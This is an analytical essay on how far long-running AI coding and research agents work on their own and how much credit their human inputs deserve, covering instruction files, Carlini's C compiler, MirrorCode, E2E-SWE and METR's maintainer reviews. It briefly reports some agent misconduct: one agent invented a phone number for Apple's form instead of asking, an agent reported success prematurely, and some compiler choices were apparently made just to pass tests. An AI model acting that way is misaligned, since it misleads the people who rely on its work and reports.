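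Skill and knowledge are harder to separate than this suggests. Adding "renew tokens before they expire" to the file would probably have got the agent through that task. Khatri's result shows that ordinary instruction files don't contain such lines, so the model deserves some credit when it succeeds. The result doesn't rule out that a file could have helped, but one that helped in this way would have supplied part of the solution.

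The file seemed to change how Claude Code worked on one repository, a compiler called opshin. Its AGENTS.md warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt with no file, 2.44 times with the file and 1.67 times with the notes, which for this repository had the same content as the file. Average time fell from about 45 minutes to 34. Khatri found this pattern only after looking for explanations, and it comes from a handful of tasks, one of which went slightly the other way. Codex's times hardly changed. Still, a model can't easily tell that a test suite is slow before running it, so one would expect the warning to save time.

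### Time and cost

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found a more general saving. They had Codex recreate 124 small changes from ten repositories, once with the AGENTS.md and once without. With the file, the median time fell 29%, from 99 seconds to 70, and the median amount of text the model produced fell 17%. The median total, including text the model read, barely changed.

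These results are hard to reconcile with the higher costs in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment. Khatri suggests that the two studies disagree because they used different families of agents, but Gloaguen and colleagues tested Codex too, and its costs rose. The difference in tasks may be a better explanation, though neither study tested it. Lulla and colleagues chose changes of at most 100 lines and kept only repositories whose instruction files described the project, its structure and its conventions. On a job that takes a minute or two, not having to search for the right folder saves an agent a large fraction of its time. On a bigger job, instructions to test and check everything may add more work than the overview saves.

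Lulla and colleagues also did not measure whether the code was correct. They looked at 50 of the outputs to make sure the agent had made a real attempt. Because an agent can finish sooner by doing less checking, their result is evidence only about speed.

### What experiments of this size can rule out

A null result means little unless the experiment had enough statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that exists. Khatri's experiment had low power because the agents either always passed or always failed most of the tasks, and such tasks can't show whether the file has an effect. In Khatri's simulations, 17 tasks with three attempts each detected a true effect of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect with 80% power would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks.

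The null result on 17 tasks therefore excludes only large effects. Khatri also derives tighter limits, of 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex, by resampling the observed results, but cautions that they don't replace a larger experiment. But the advice to add tasks rather than attempts seems too strong, because going from three attempts to ten in the simulations raised the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%.

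Gloaguen and colleagues used 138 tasks and four agents, so they could detect smaller effects. Their 2.4-point gain and its p-value imply a 95% range from roughly a one-point loss to a six-point gain. This is evidence against a large benefit from developers' files on tasks of this kind, but a five-point gain, which many teams would want, remains possible.

### From single issues to long runs

All of these tasks were single issues with fairly full descriptions, and an agent could finish one in minutes or, at most, about an hour. None of the experiments compared multi-day runs with and without an instruction file, so they provide no direct evidence of how much such a file contributes to the runs that companies announce as autonomous.

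The effect may well be larger in long runs, because the file can carry information from one session to the next. Without the warning about slow tests, each new session could waste time rediscovering that they are slow. If 100 similar tasks each saved the ten minutes saved on opshin, the total would be about 17 hours.

The file can also keep many agents to the same conventions and limits, as the list of forbidden libraries did in Cursor's later browser run. A benchmark of separate tasks can't measure that benefit, because each task has its own description and the agent never has to build on code written by a hundred others.

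Other evidence suggests that the files may become less effective, or even harmful, as a run goes on. A study cited in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) found that agents became less likely to follow rules as they wrote more code within a session. Starting a new session may help, since the harness then reloads the file. The file can also go out of date as the agents change the program it describes, and an agent may act on an outdated instruction. Zarzycki found that 74% of instructions gave no reason, which makes it hard for a person or an agent to tell when a rule no longer applies.

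Agents can also edit the file during the run. The file then contains both people's instructions and the model's own memory, and the version in the finished repository may be very different from the one people supplied.

### How to credit work that relied on an instruction file

**A published run should include the agent instruction file and its versions.** The starting version is part of the input package, and later versions show what changed during the run and when. Public repositories don't always contain these files. *Agentic Much?* identified 2,606 projects with no visible agent files whose developers had set version control to ignore them. A missing AGENTS.md therefore doesn't show that the agent had no standing instructions.

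Developers should mark which lines a person wrote when the lines are added, because the commit history is often a poor guide later. According to Zarzycki, 7.5% of the projects with rules about commit messages forbid agents to mention AI in those messages. It also matters where the idea for a line came from. If a person tells the agent to remember never to delete an entry, and the agent adds that rule to the file, the person made the decision even though the model typed the line.

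**An instruction file should separate facts about the repository from hints at the solution.** Suppose the file for the expense-splitting program from the previous section contained these four lines at the end of a run.

| Line in the file (invented) | Origin | Effect on the model's credit |
|---|---|---|
| The full tests take 25 minutes; use the quick ones while you work. | Person, before the run | Saves time; the model keeps the credit for the code |
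| Calculate in whole cents. | Person, before the run | The person made this design decision |
| First pair a debtor with someone owed exactly the same amount. | Person, before the run | The person supplied part of the method for finding the fewest payments |
| The import function fails on blank lines. | Agent, during the run | The model found this fact and recorded it unaided |

All four lines would look alike in a count of words or interventions, but the third reduces the model's credit for the hardest part of the program much more than the first does. Some lines are hard to classify, such as "The payment code must handle equal debts separately", which describes the program but also suggests how to fix it. Treating an unclear line as a hint is safer, because a mistake then understates the model's share.

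To test the file's effect in a long run, an experimenter can go back to saved versions of the project, remove the file and give an agent a sample of the original tasks again. The experimenter should also report which other documentation stayed in place, because Gloaguen and colleagues found that the file mattered more when there was no other documentation.

A sample of ten or twenty tasks can't measure a difference of a few points, but it can show when an agent depends heavily on a particular line, such as when it fails every time without it. The logs can also show changes that the pass rate doesn't capture, like the repeated full test runs on opshin.

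This test tends to understate the file's contribution when the sample comes from late in the run. Hundreds of commits may already follow the file's conventions, so an agent can copy them from the code without the file. Tasks from the first day give a fairer comparison because little of the code follows those conventions yet. The best comparison would repeat the whole run without the file, but few teams will pay for that.

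## Tests, reference programs and harnesses: the C compiler built by Claude

An agent can run a test after each change to find out whether the program now works. In a long run, these results matter more than the advice in an instruction file, because nobody else is there to check. One of the best-documented examples is a C compiler that a team of Claude agents wrote in early 2026. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions for a processor, and C is the main language of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

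### Sixteen agents and one prompt

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set up a shared repository and 16 agents, each with its own copy in an isolated environment. A short script started a Claude Code session and, whenever it ended, started another with the same prompt. The prompt described the problem and included instructions to break it into small pieces, keep track of the work, choose the next piece and carry on until the result was perfect.

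Lin's first agent at Cursor had reported success long before achieving it. In Carlini's loop, such a report did no harm because a new session then began. The loop had no exit, though one agent once stopped it by accidentally killing every shell on its machine, including the one running the script.

The agents chose their own tasks without a planner, and most took whatever seemed the next most obvious problem. An agent claimed a task by saving a small text file with the task's name. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the other agents' changes with its own, uploaded the result and deleted the claim file.

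The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The agents had no internet access. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 140 million tokens (small units of text) and a compiler written in about 100,000 lines of Rust. That is about 1,400 tokens per finished line, and a line of code rarely takes more than a few dozen, so most of the output must have been reasoning, commands, and code that later sessions replaced.

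According to Carlini, the compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It also compiles several large open-source programs and passes 99% of most compiler test suites, including a notoriously hard one from GCC, the compiler that Linux developers have traditionally used.

### What Carlini supplied

Carlini writes that most of his effort "went into designing the environment around Claude". The table lists what he contributed.

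| Input | What it settled for the agents |
|---|---|
| Goal | A C compiler from scratch, with no outside dependencies, compatible with GCC and able to build Linux |
| Design choices | Support for several kinds of processor, and an internal form of the program that makes optimisation easier |
| Loop, isolated copies and task claims | When to work and how to avoid doing the same task twice |
| Test suites | What counts as correct |
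| Build scripts and checks for open-source programs | Which real programs to try |
| Short test reports and a fast test mode | How much output to read and how long to spend testing |
| Roles for some agents | How much work goes into quality rather than new features |
| Continuous-integration check | That new code must not break old code |
| GCC as a reference program | Which part of the kernel each agent should debug |

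Carlini watched for mistakes the agents were making and designed new tests to catch them, so a new test could serve as a correction. When new features began to break old ones near the end, he added continuous integration, an automatic check that runs the tests on every change, and enforced it strictly. He made these corrections while the project was under way, whereas Lin's team corrected FastRender by rewriting the instructions between runs.

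Some inputs compensated for particular weaknesses of the model. Long test reports filled its context window, so the tests printed a few lines and saved the rest to a file, with the word ERROR and the cause on the same line so that a text search would find both. Claude also had no sense of time and would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent had its own sample, which stayed the same from run to run so that the agent could see whether it had broken anything.

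The roles also set priorities. One agent merged duplicate code, another made the compiler faster, and a third worked on the speed of the compiled programs. A fourth criticised the design from a Rust developer's standpoint and restructured the code, and a fifth wrote documentation.

harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent test of the compiler, sums up the human part by saying that a person "only guided the process by writing test cases". That leaves out most of the table, and it makes the tests sound like a minor contribution. The news article *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* goes the other way and calls any claim of autonomous work "dubious" because of everything Carlini built around the agents.

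### How GCC split one failure into many

At first the agents could easily work in parallel because the test suites contained hundreds of independent tests, and each agent picked a different failing one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on getting a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite, to compile.

The kernel could not be divided among the agents in this way, because it either compiles or it doesn't. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes, so running 16 was no more useful than running one.

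Carlini's remedy was a new test harness that used GCC as a reference program:

1. The harness picks most of the kernel's files at random and compiles them with GCC. It compiles the remaining files with Claude's compiler.
2. It combines all the files into one kernel and tests whether that kernel works.
3. If the kernel works, the new compiler has handled its share of the files correctly, and the fault must lie elsewhere.
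4. If the kernel fails, the fault is in the new compiler's share, because GCC is known to be reliable. The harness compiles some of those files with GCC instead and tests again, which narrows the search.
5. The agent works out what the new compiler got wrong in the remaining files and corrects it.

Because each agent started with a different random share, the agents found different bugs. An invented example shows how well this can work. In harshanu.space's test, the Linux 6.9 kernel had 2,844 C files. Suppose the new compiler gets 50 of them wrong, and any one of these is enough to stop the kernel from working. If it compiles every file, every attempt fails, and the failure gives no clue which files are to blame. If it compiles a random 2%, or about 57 files, the chance that exactly one of them is faulty is

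$$50 \times 0.02 \times 0.98^{49} \approx 0.37$$

In another 36% of cases, none of the 57 files is faulty and the agent can draw a new sample. When one is faulty, the agent can find it in at most six builds by halving the number of suspect files each time. If two agents have each isolated a faulty file, there is a 1 in 50 chance that they found the same one.

The method depended on Carlini's decision at the start to ask for compatibility with GCC, because files from two compilers can work together in one kernel only if both follow the same conventions. Random sampling was not enough on its own, because some pairs of files worked separately but failed together. To find these pairs, the project used delta debugging, which repeatedly removes parts of a failing combination until only the parts needed for the failure remain.

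Carlini steered the agents, even if he never wrote to any of them. They had been stuck, and they started making progress again because he noticed, worked out why and gave each of them a smaller problem with its own check. Nobody told them what code to write. GCC showed where a fault was, but an agent still had to understand and repair it.

### What the compiler could not do

Linux needs 16-bit code for one stage of starting up on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs. The new compiler calls GCC for this stage because its own version came to more than 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows only 32. The agents worked last on the assembler, which turns the compiler's output into machine code, and the linker, which joins the pieces into one program. Both were still unreliable, and Carlini's demonstration used GCC's versions. Programs from the new compiler ran slower than programs from GCC with all its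 optimisations turned off.

Carlini tried hard to get Opus 4.6 past several of these limits but mostly failed, because new features and bug fixes kept breaking what already worked. The continuous-integration check could detect the breakage but could not make the model better at avoiding it. At least some of the remaining problems therefore probably came from the model's limits rather than from gaps in the direction it was given.

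Outsiders soon found faults that Carlini's tests had missed. The example program in the compiler's own README failed on a fresh installation of two common versions of Linux because the compiler did not look in the right folder for standard files. In harshanu.space's test, the compiler translated all 2,844 kernel files without an error, but the linker then reported 40,784 errors and produced no kernel. harshanu.space attributes these errors to the compiler's output. The test shows that Carlini's headline result was hard to reproduce, but it doesn't refute his claim, since a different assembler or configuration may explain the failure.

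harshanu.space also compiled SQLite and ran 42 database operations. All the results were correct, but the benchmark took 2 hours and 6 minutes, compared with 10.3 seconds for SQLite compiled by GCC without optimisation. The resulting figure of "737 times slower" is misleading, because one operation took 98% of the time. The others together took roughly ten times as long as with GCC. The compiler also accepted the usual settings for faster code and ignored them, producing identical files with and without them. Carlini had made one agent responsible for fast output, but he describes tests only of correctness, not of the speed of compiled programs. The agents may simply have done better at what they could measure.

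Chris Lattner reviewed the code and its history in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He created LLVM, the compiler framework that many modern languages use, and Clang, GCC's main rival for C. He calls Claude's compiler a "competent textbook implementation" of the sort a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project, and he considers that remarkable. The first major commit laid out almost the whole architecture, which follows LLVM closely, down to the names of individual instructions. Carlini's few design choices don't account for so much detail. Lattner attributes the resemblance to the training data and says that Claude in effect translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust.

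This weakens one of Carlini's claims. He calls the work a "clean-room implementation" because the agents had no internet access, but programmers normally use that term for work by people who have not seen the original code, and the model very probably had seen it. Lattner does not object to this, since he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang, but he sees nothing novel in the result. He also thinks that several design choices were made to pass tests rather than to solve the general problem, so the compiler is unlikely to do well far beyond its test suites. If he is right, Carlini's tests shaped the design as well as checking it.

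The Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found features that add opportunities for error and little benefit, such as calculating rare floating-point expressions in advance. It also found a README in each of the 32 source directories, averaging 560 lines, and says they look like edited versions of the prompts. The model probably wrote them, since Carlini told the agents to keep extensive READMEs and says he gave no detailed instructions on how to build the compiler. If people had written those 18,000 or so lines, they would have supplied much of the design.

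### Was the work the model's?

Human engineers also receive tests and tools, and nobody credits their compilers to the people who wrote the test suites. Clang's developers had the same help, including GCC as a reference, yet one Hacker News commenter spent nearly a decade at Google getting Clang to build the Linux kernel. Some of that decade probably went into changing the kernel so that it no longer depended on GCC, which would have made the job easier for every later compiler. Still, the comparison suggests that tests and a reference compiler don't make the rest of the work easy.

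Carlini's results with earlier models suggest the same. He used the C compiler as a test across the Claude 4 series. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Carlini does not say how much he improved the harness between models, so we can't attribute the later success entirely to the model. But the same kind of help had not been enough for the earlier models.

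This evidence supports the claim that Opus 4.6, given good tests, a reference compiler and a harness that kept it working, could write a C compiler that handles large real programs, but it doesn't show that the model could have run the project.

The opposing view is that making progress measurable was the hardest step, and that a person did it. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a critic who points out that an engineer had to redesign the tests, add the continuous-integration check and find a way around the kernel bug. The fact that the agents stalled is good evidence for this view, and it supports the claim that these agents, in this harness, did not organise their own work well enough to build the kernel.

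The evidence doesn't show that this step was the hardest. Carlini spent most of his time on the environment, but he had handed everything else over to the agents, so his time shows only where the human effort went. The model might also have found the GCC method without him. Replacing parts of a failing program until the fault appears is a standard way to debug, and the model had probably come across it many times in training. Someone could test this by restoring the repository from the day the agents got stuck, telling a new team of agents only that they keep overwriting one another's fixes, and seeing whether they find a way to divide the problem. If they did, the human contribution would be noticing that the agents needed a method, rather than inventing it.

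### MirrorCode: fixed inputs for every model

Carlini changed his inputs as he went, but a benchmark can fix them in advance. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes one such benchmark in *MirrorCode*. It built the benchmark with METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Each task is to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The 25 programs range from small utilities to interpreters and tools for biologists.

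As Epoch AI explains, an agent may run the original program with any input but can't see its source code. It also gets the documentation, example tests and a tool that scores its code against those tests. It has no internet access. To solve a task, its program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, and an average of 34% of the tests are hidden from the agent. The scoring machine doesn't have the original program, so the agent's program can't call it.

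The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode* reports the results from MirrorCode's launch in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%. All the models reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none rebuilt a large one. Failed attempts still typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Developers have released stronger models since. Epoch AI's current leaderboard leaves out the small programs and sets different limits on time and computation, so its scores can't be compared with those from the launch.

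Opus 4.7's best-known result was rebuilding gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which is strictly a failure, but Epoch AI reasonably treats them as nearly perfect. Another run, on one of the largest tasks, lasted 19 days "without human intervention" and cost $2,600. It presumably failed too, since no model had solved a large task at launch.

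The phrase is more informative here than in most announcements, because the inputs are public and identical for every model. They also give the model a lot of help. If an agent rebuilding the expense-splitting program from the earlier example could run an existing version, it could enter a €10 cost for three flatmates and see who pays the extra cent. It could also enter Ana's €60 and Ben's €30 and see a single payment from Cleo, which would show that the program combines debts. Under the medium specification, the agent had to make both decisions itself, but with a reference program it only has to find out what somebody else decided.

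Running the original would not show the agent how to find the fewest payments or how to organise the code. A model that succeeds at MirrorCode therefore deserves credit for the methods and the structure, but the original's developers decided what the program does. The credit for the methods is somewhat uncertain, because the originals are open-source and the models were probably trained on their code. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they seemed to have memorised. So memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the results, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

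Carlini spent most of his effort on giving the agent a way to measure its progress. MirrorCode also provides one, in the form of many separate tests that the agent can use from the start. A high score therefore shows what a model can do once somebody has set up such a measure, but not whether the model could have set one up itself.

### A specification and nothing else

*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, provides neither a reference program nor visible tests. It has 186 tasks in 11 programming languages. The agent starts with a written specification and an empty folder, and has four hours to build a complete program that must pass every hidden test.

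| Input | C compiler | MirrorCode | E2E-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | Goal and a few design choices | Documentation of the original | Specification, typically about 17,000 characters |
| Reference program | GCC | The original program | None |
| Tests the agent can run | Many, with more added during the work | Fixed examples | Only those it writes itself |
| Human help during the work | Yes | None | None |

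Claude Opus 5 solved 67.7% of the E2E-SWE tasks, the best result among 13 models. Opus 4.6, the model that wrote the C compiler, solved only 22.6%, although the original programs were much smaller than the compiler, with a median of 7,400 lines. The comparison can't show how much Carlini's tests and harness helped, because other conditions differed too. Opus 4.6 had one agent and four hours for each E2E-SWE task, compared with 16 agents and two weeks for the compiler. E2E-SWE also had a stricter standard and would fail a compiler that passed 99% of its tests, a result that Carlini's account treats as a success.

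The gap between the two Claude models is easier to interpret because they had the same specifications and harness. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the model, although Opus 5 also ran at a higher reasoning setting. The help models need for a given task can evidently fall a lot within one year.

GPT-5.5 scored 46.1% on E2E-SWE and 44% on MirrorCode. The two benchmarks use different programs and limits, so comparing these scores doesn't show whether a reference program helps. Measuring its value would require running the same tasks with and without one.

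E2E-SWE's specifications are also far more complete than nearly any real project has at the start. An engineer wrote the hidden tests first and then a specification covering every behaviour they check, with a language model doing much of the drafting. Without that coverage, a failed test might only show that the agent had guessed differently from the engineer.

Poor tests are common. Ding and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit of 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that models kept failing. The audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of those tasks. They also cite a study of SWE-Bench Pro in which hidden tests rejected reasonable solutions in 24% of the 789 attempts examined. In their own benchmark, they attribute 2.2% of outcomes to faulty tasks, but the judge was Claude Opus 5, one of the models they were testing.

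### Code that passes the tests and still gets refused

Code can also pass a project's tests without being good enough for its developers to accept. In August 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to accept. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. The reviewers estimated that each of the four would need about 26 minutes of repair, a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task.

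That result came from one early-2025 model and a handful of submissions, and METR's staff would not have had to maintain the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) addressed most of these limitations. Four maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models without knowing who or what had written them. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, and the main analysis covered those that had passed its tests.

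The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, which shows how much maintainers' judgements vary. METR therefore scaled the results so that 68% counted as 100%. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Across all attempts, the models' average success rate was 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when tests did.

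The maintainers rejected some changes over style or the project's conventions. They rejected others because the change broke other code or did not solve the problem, even though the tests had passed. The study probably overstated the agents' performance in one respect, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, and every passing submission in the earlier study had lacked tests.

OpenAI argues in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that models have increasingly seen the benchmark's problems in training. That makes the pass rates less trustworthy, but it doesn't obviously explain the gap, since a memorized copy of the accepted solution should have satisfied the maintainers too. The study's age is a bigger limitation, because the newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

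Nobody has carried out a comparable blind review of a program the size of the C compiler. Carlini considers the compiler's code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert Rust programmer would write, and he warns that it is easy to see tests pass and wrongly assume the job is done.

The agents had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human contributor would normally read the objections and revise the change. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and some of the refused changes might have needed only a sentence or two of human feedback.

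## Steering during the run: how much agents need and what it changes

METR's maintainers might have accepted some of the changes they refused if the agent had been given a sentence or two of feedback. The model would then lose less credit for feedback like "Please add a test", which leaves the work to the agent, than for "the bug is in the date parser", which does part of it.

### Six kinds of intervention

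The table sorts interventions by what the person supplies, with invented examples from the expense-splitting program.

| What the person supplies | Example | What the model loses credit for |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to continue | "Yes, go ahead and run the tests." | Nothing in the program |
| Removal of an outside obstacle | Restarting a crashed machine | Nothing in the program |
| Missing information | "The old data file stores amounts in cents." | Finding that fact, if the agent could have found it |
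| Correction of an error | "Cleo's balance is wrong." | Noticing the fault |
| New direction | "Combine the debts across the flat." | That design decision |
| Code | Rewriting the payment function | That function |

The first two take no credit away from the model. A script with no information about the project could approve every command or restart a machine, so neither act adds anything to the program. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PostTrainBench, where agents try to improve small language models. Someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up. A timer could have sent those prompts, so GPT-5.5 still gets credit for the models it trained, but not for using its full time unprompted.

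An approval can also hide a decision, as when a person rejects two of the agent's plans before accepting a third.

Human input that supplies missing information is the hardest kind to classify. No engineer could work out from the code which flatmate moved out last week, so supplying that fact doesn't reduce the model's share of the engineering. But if the fact was in a file the agent had failed to read, the person was correcting the agent's oversight.

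Corrections vary in how much of the solution they contain. Suppose the program loses a cent whenever three flatmates share €10. The person could say that the totals look wrong, give the €10 example, explain that the program rounds each share before adding them up, or tell the agent to let the payer cover the leftover cent. The agent still has to find a failing case, a cause and a fix after the first message, but only has to make the change after the last.

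### The app that needed one avoidable intervention

In Kapoor and colleagues' App Store run, none of the five interventions supplied code or a design decision. Four granted permissions or dealt with outside obstacles, including Apple's block on simulated clicks in security dialogs. The researchers count only the fifth, over the mislaid login details, as avoidable. The agent then found a stored key that made signing in unnecessary. The model deserves credit for the app and for finding the key, but not for keeping track of its own information over the ten-day run.

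While filling in Apple's form, the agent made up a phone number from a range reserved for fiction instead of asking for one. Nobody noticed until the researchers reviewed the logs. They suspect that judging the agent on avoidable requests for help encouraged it to invent the number. A low number of interventions can therefore mean that the agent guessed when it should have asked.

The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took only $25 of that, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had finished its review. Partway through the wait, the agent decided, without anyone suggesting it, to hand these checks to subagents and keep shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

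Apple approved the app, although its sound switch does nothing and its screenshots have visible formatting errors. Anyone who tried the app before submission could have reported both faults. The count of one avoidable intervention measures only the help the agent received, and a better app would have required more help. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the run can't show how the agent would have handled a rejection.

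### Plans, test results and guidance

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested what steering adds by giving the same agents the same tasks with different amounts of help. Their benchmark, *LongCLI-Bench*, has 20 long command-line tasks, including building a program from scratch, adding features, fixing bugs and restructuring code. The tasks come from university assignments and real work, and would take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average. The researchers chose them from over 1,000 candidates, leaving out those that Codex already handled well. To pass, an agent has to meet every new requirement without breaking anything that worked before.

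The researchers compared five conditions:

- The agent works alone and has one attempt.
- It sees the test results after each attempt and tries again, for three rounds in total. The researchers call this self-correction.
- It gets a plan of the key steps before it starts, without code.
- It may ask a person for guidance up to three times. The person explains what to do next but refuses requests for code.
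- It gets the plan and may also ask for guidance.

| Help | Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Test results | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| Plan | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Guidance | 45.0% | 58.3% |
| Plan and guidance | 50.0% | 61.7% |

In Feng and colleagues' study, test results alone raised Claude Code's pass rate by 38 percentage points, and the most human help raised it by 45. With only 20 tasks, each task is worth 5 points, so the difference is one or two tasks. These figures don't support the claim in their abstract that the gains from self-correction are "marginal" and those from human help significantly higher.

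The plan's clearer advantage was speed. Claude Code took about 15 minutes per task with a plan and 44 with three rounds of test results. The plan and the guidance each added about 42 points alone but only 45 together, so people who write a good plan before the run can avoid much of the steering, at least on tasks like these. Writing a good plan may require a lot of knowledge, though. Each of these tasks already had a human-written solution, and a person steering a new project has nothing like that to draw on.

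Claude Code passed 55% of the time with test results and 58% with a plan, but these similar scores support different claims about how much the model did itself. With test results, people decided what counted as correct and the model worked out what to change, while with a plan, people also decided part of the approach.

Feng and colleagues inspected 50 failed attempts and found that simple coding mistakes rarely caused them. Agents often made a superficial change, ran the same command, got the same error and repeated this until they ran out of steps. Sometimes they rewrote working code when the fault was in the machine's set-up. A person watching could have stopped either behaviour with one sentence. But even with a plan and guidance, Claude Code failed more than a third of the time, so it had problems besides a lack of direction. Both models date from early 2026, and results on Meta's E2E-SWE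 benchmark suggest that newer ones would need less help.

### When more intervention did not help

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared seven schedules of human input in *AutoResearchClaw*, running their system on ten machine-learning topics under each schedule. The system is a 23-stage research pipeline rather than a software project. It starts from an idea, proposes hypotheses, writes and runs the code for an experiment, and drafts a paper. The human input was scripted, so nobody reacted live to what the system did.

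The table counts a paper as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10. Liu and colleagues report acceptance as a share of valid runs, which leaves out topics that produced no usable paper, so the table shows accepted papers out of all ten topics.

| Schedule | Stages with human input | Valid runs | Accepted papers | Mean score of valid runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | 0 | 8 | 2 | 4.03 |
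| Pre-Experiment | 3 | 8 | 3 | 4.28 |
| Post-Experiment | 3 | 6 | 3 | 5.08 |
| Gate-Only | 3 | 10 | 5 | 5.03 |
| CoPilot | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7.27 |
| Thorough | 8 | 7 | 3 | 4.86 |
| Step-by-Step | 23 | 10 | 5 | 5.19 |

Under the CoPilot schedule, people gave advice on the choice of literature, the hypotheses, the experiment's design, the analysis, the draft and the final check. This schedule did best, ahead of Step-by-Step, in which people gave input at all 23 stages. Liu and colleagues explain that most Step-by-Step interventions were mere approvals, which added "noise without information".

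That explanation is doubtful. Step-by-Step covered the same six stages as CoPilot and, by the researchers' description, supplied the same advice there, so the approvals at the other 17 stages would have had to do real harm. With ten topics, the difference between seven accepted papers and five could easily be chance. The difference between seven and two is less likely to be, since chance would produce a gap that large only about 7% of the time. Liu and colleagues also count the interventions in two ways, reporting 6 for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step in their table but 19 and 29 in their text.

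One topic shows what the advice contributed. The system had to compare methods of cross-validation, which researchers use to estimate how well a model will do on new data. Without human input, it reported exactly zero error for all eight methods. An automatic check flagged the identical results, but the system still wrote a paper, which could not show how the methods compared. The CoPilot script included instructions to check that the methods gave different results, that the slowest one could finish within the time limit, and that the logged results supported every claim in the paper. The paper written with this advice scored 8, while the one written without human input scored 4.

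Advice that precise is much easier to write after seeing a run fail, as Lin's team found with its browser. The scores for this topic also came from the pipeline's own quality check, a stage where the CoPilot schedule includes advice, so they are weaker evidence than a judgement from outside the system.

In a separate comparison on 25 topics, CoPilot input only slightly raised the scores for writing code (from 0.94 to 0.97) and running it (from 0.56 to 0.58). The score for analysing the results rose more, from 0.44 to 0.52. The harness affected the overall score more than human input did. AI Scientist v2, an earlier research system running on the same model, scored 0.42, while Liu and colleagues' system scored 0.60 without human input and 0.65 with it.

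### Good engineering, rejected research

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research without human guidance. They used the central questions of two then-unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was whether changing a language model's weights could control each of its personality traits separately. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data had become unreliable because the new data differed from the old.

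The papers' authors wrote out the questions without hinting at an approach. People also supplied a virtual machine, internet access, GPUs, $3,000 of model use per question, and several AI tools for reviewing drafts. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness and had 120 hours.

People intervened three times. They repaired a fault in the harness, gave the agents permission to continue for another 24 hours, and asked for a clearer rewrite of the papers, which were nearly unreadable. Only the last corrected the agents' own work, and none of the three supplied a research idea.

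The agents did the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, fixed problems that came up with rented processors and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the runs, nine of eleven colleagues who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. In the personality run, the agent had planned about two days of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. In the other run, the agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had more than 100 hours left. It wrote a paper arguing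 that no such detector could work. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the points that the human experts later made. For example, it called the personality traits hand-picked before an expert objected that they "appear hand-picked". The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave fatal objections about as much weight as minor ones.

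A person who only passed on criticism would therefore probably have changed little. The agents needed somebody to decide which objection was fatal and tell them to start again. That would have been a new direction, and whoever gave it would deserve part of the credit for any discovery that followed. Kirgis and colleagues did not test this, because they did no runs with human guidance on either question.

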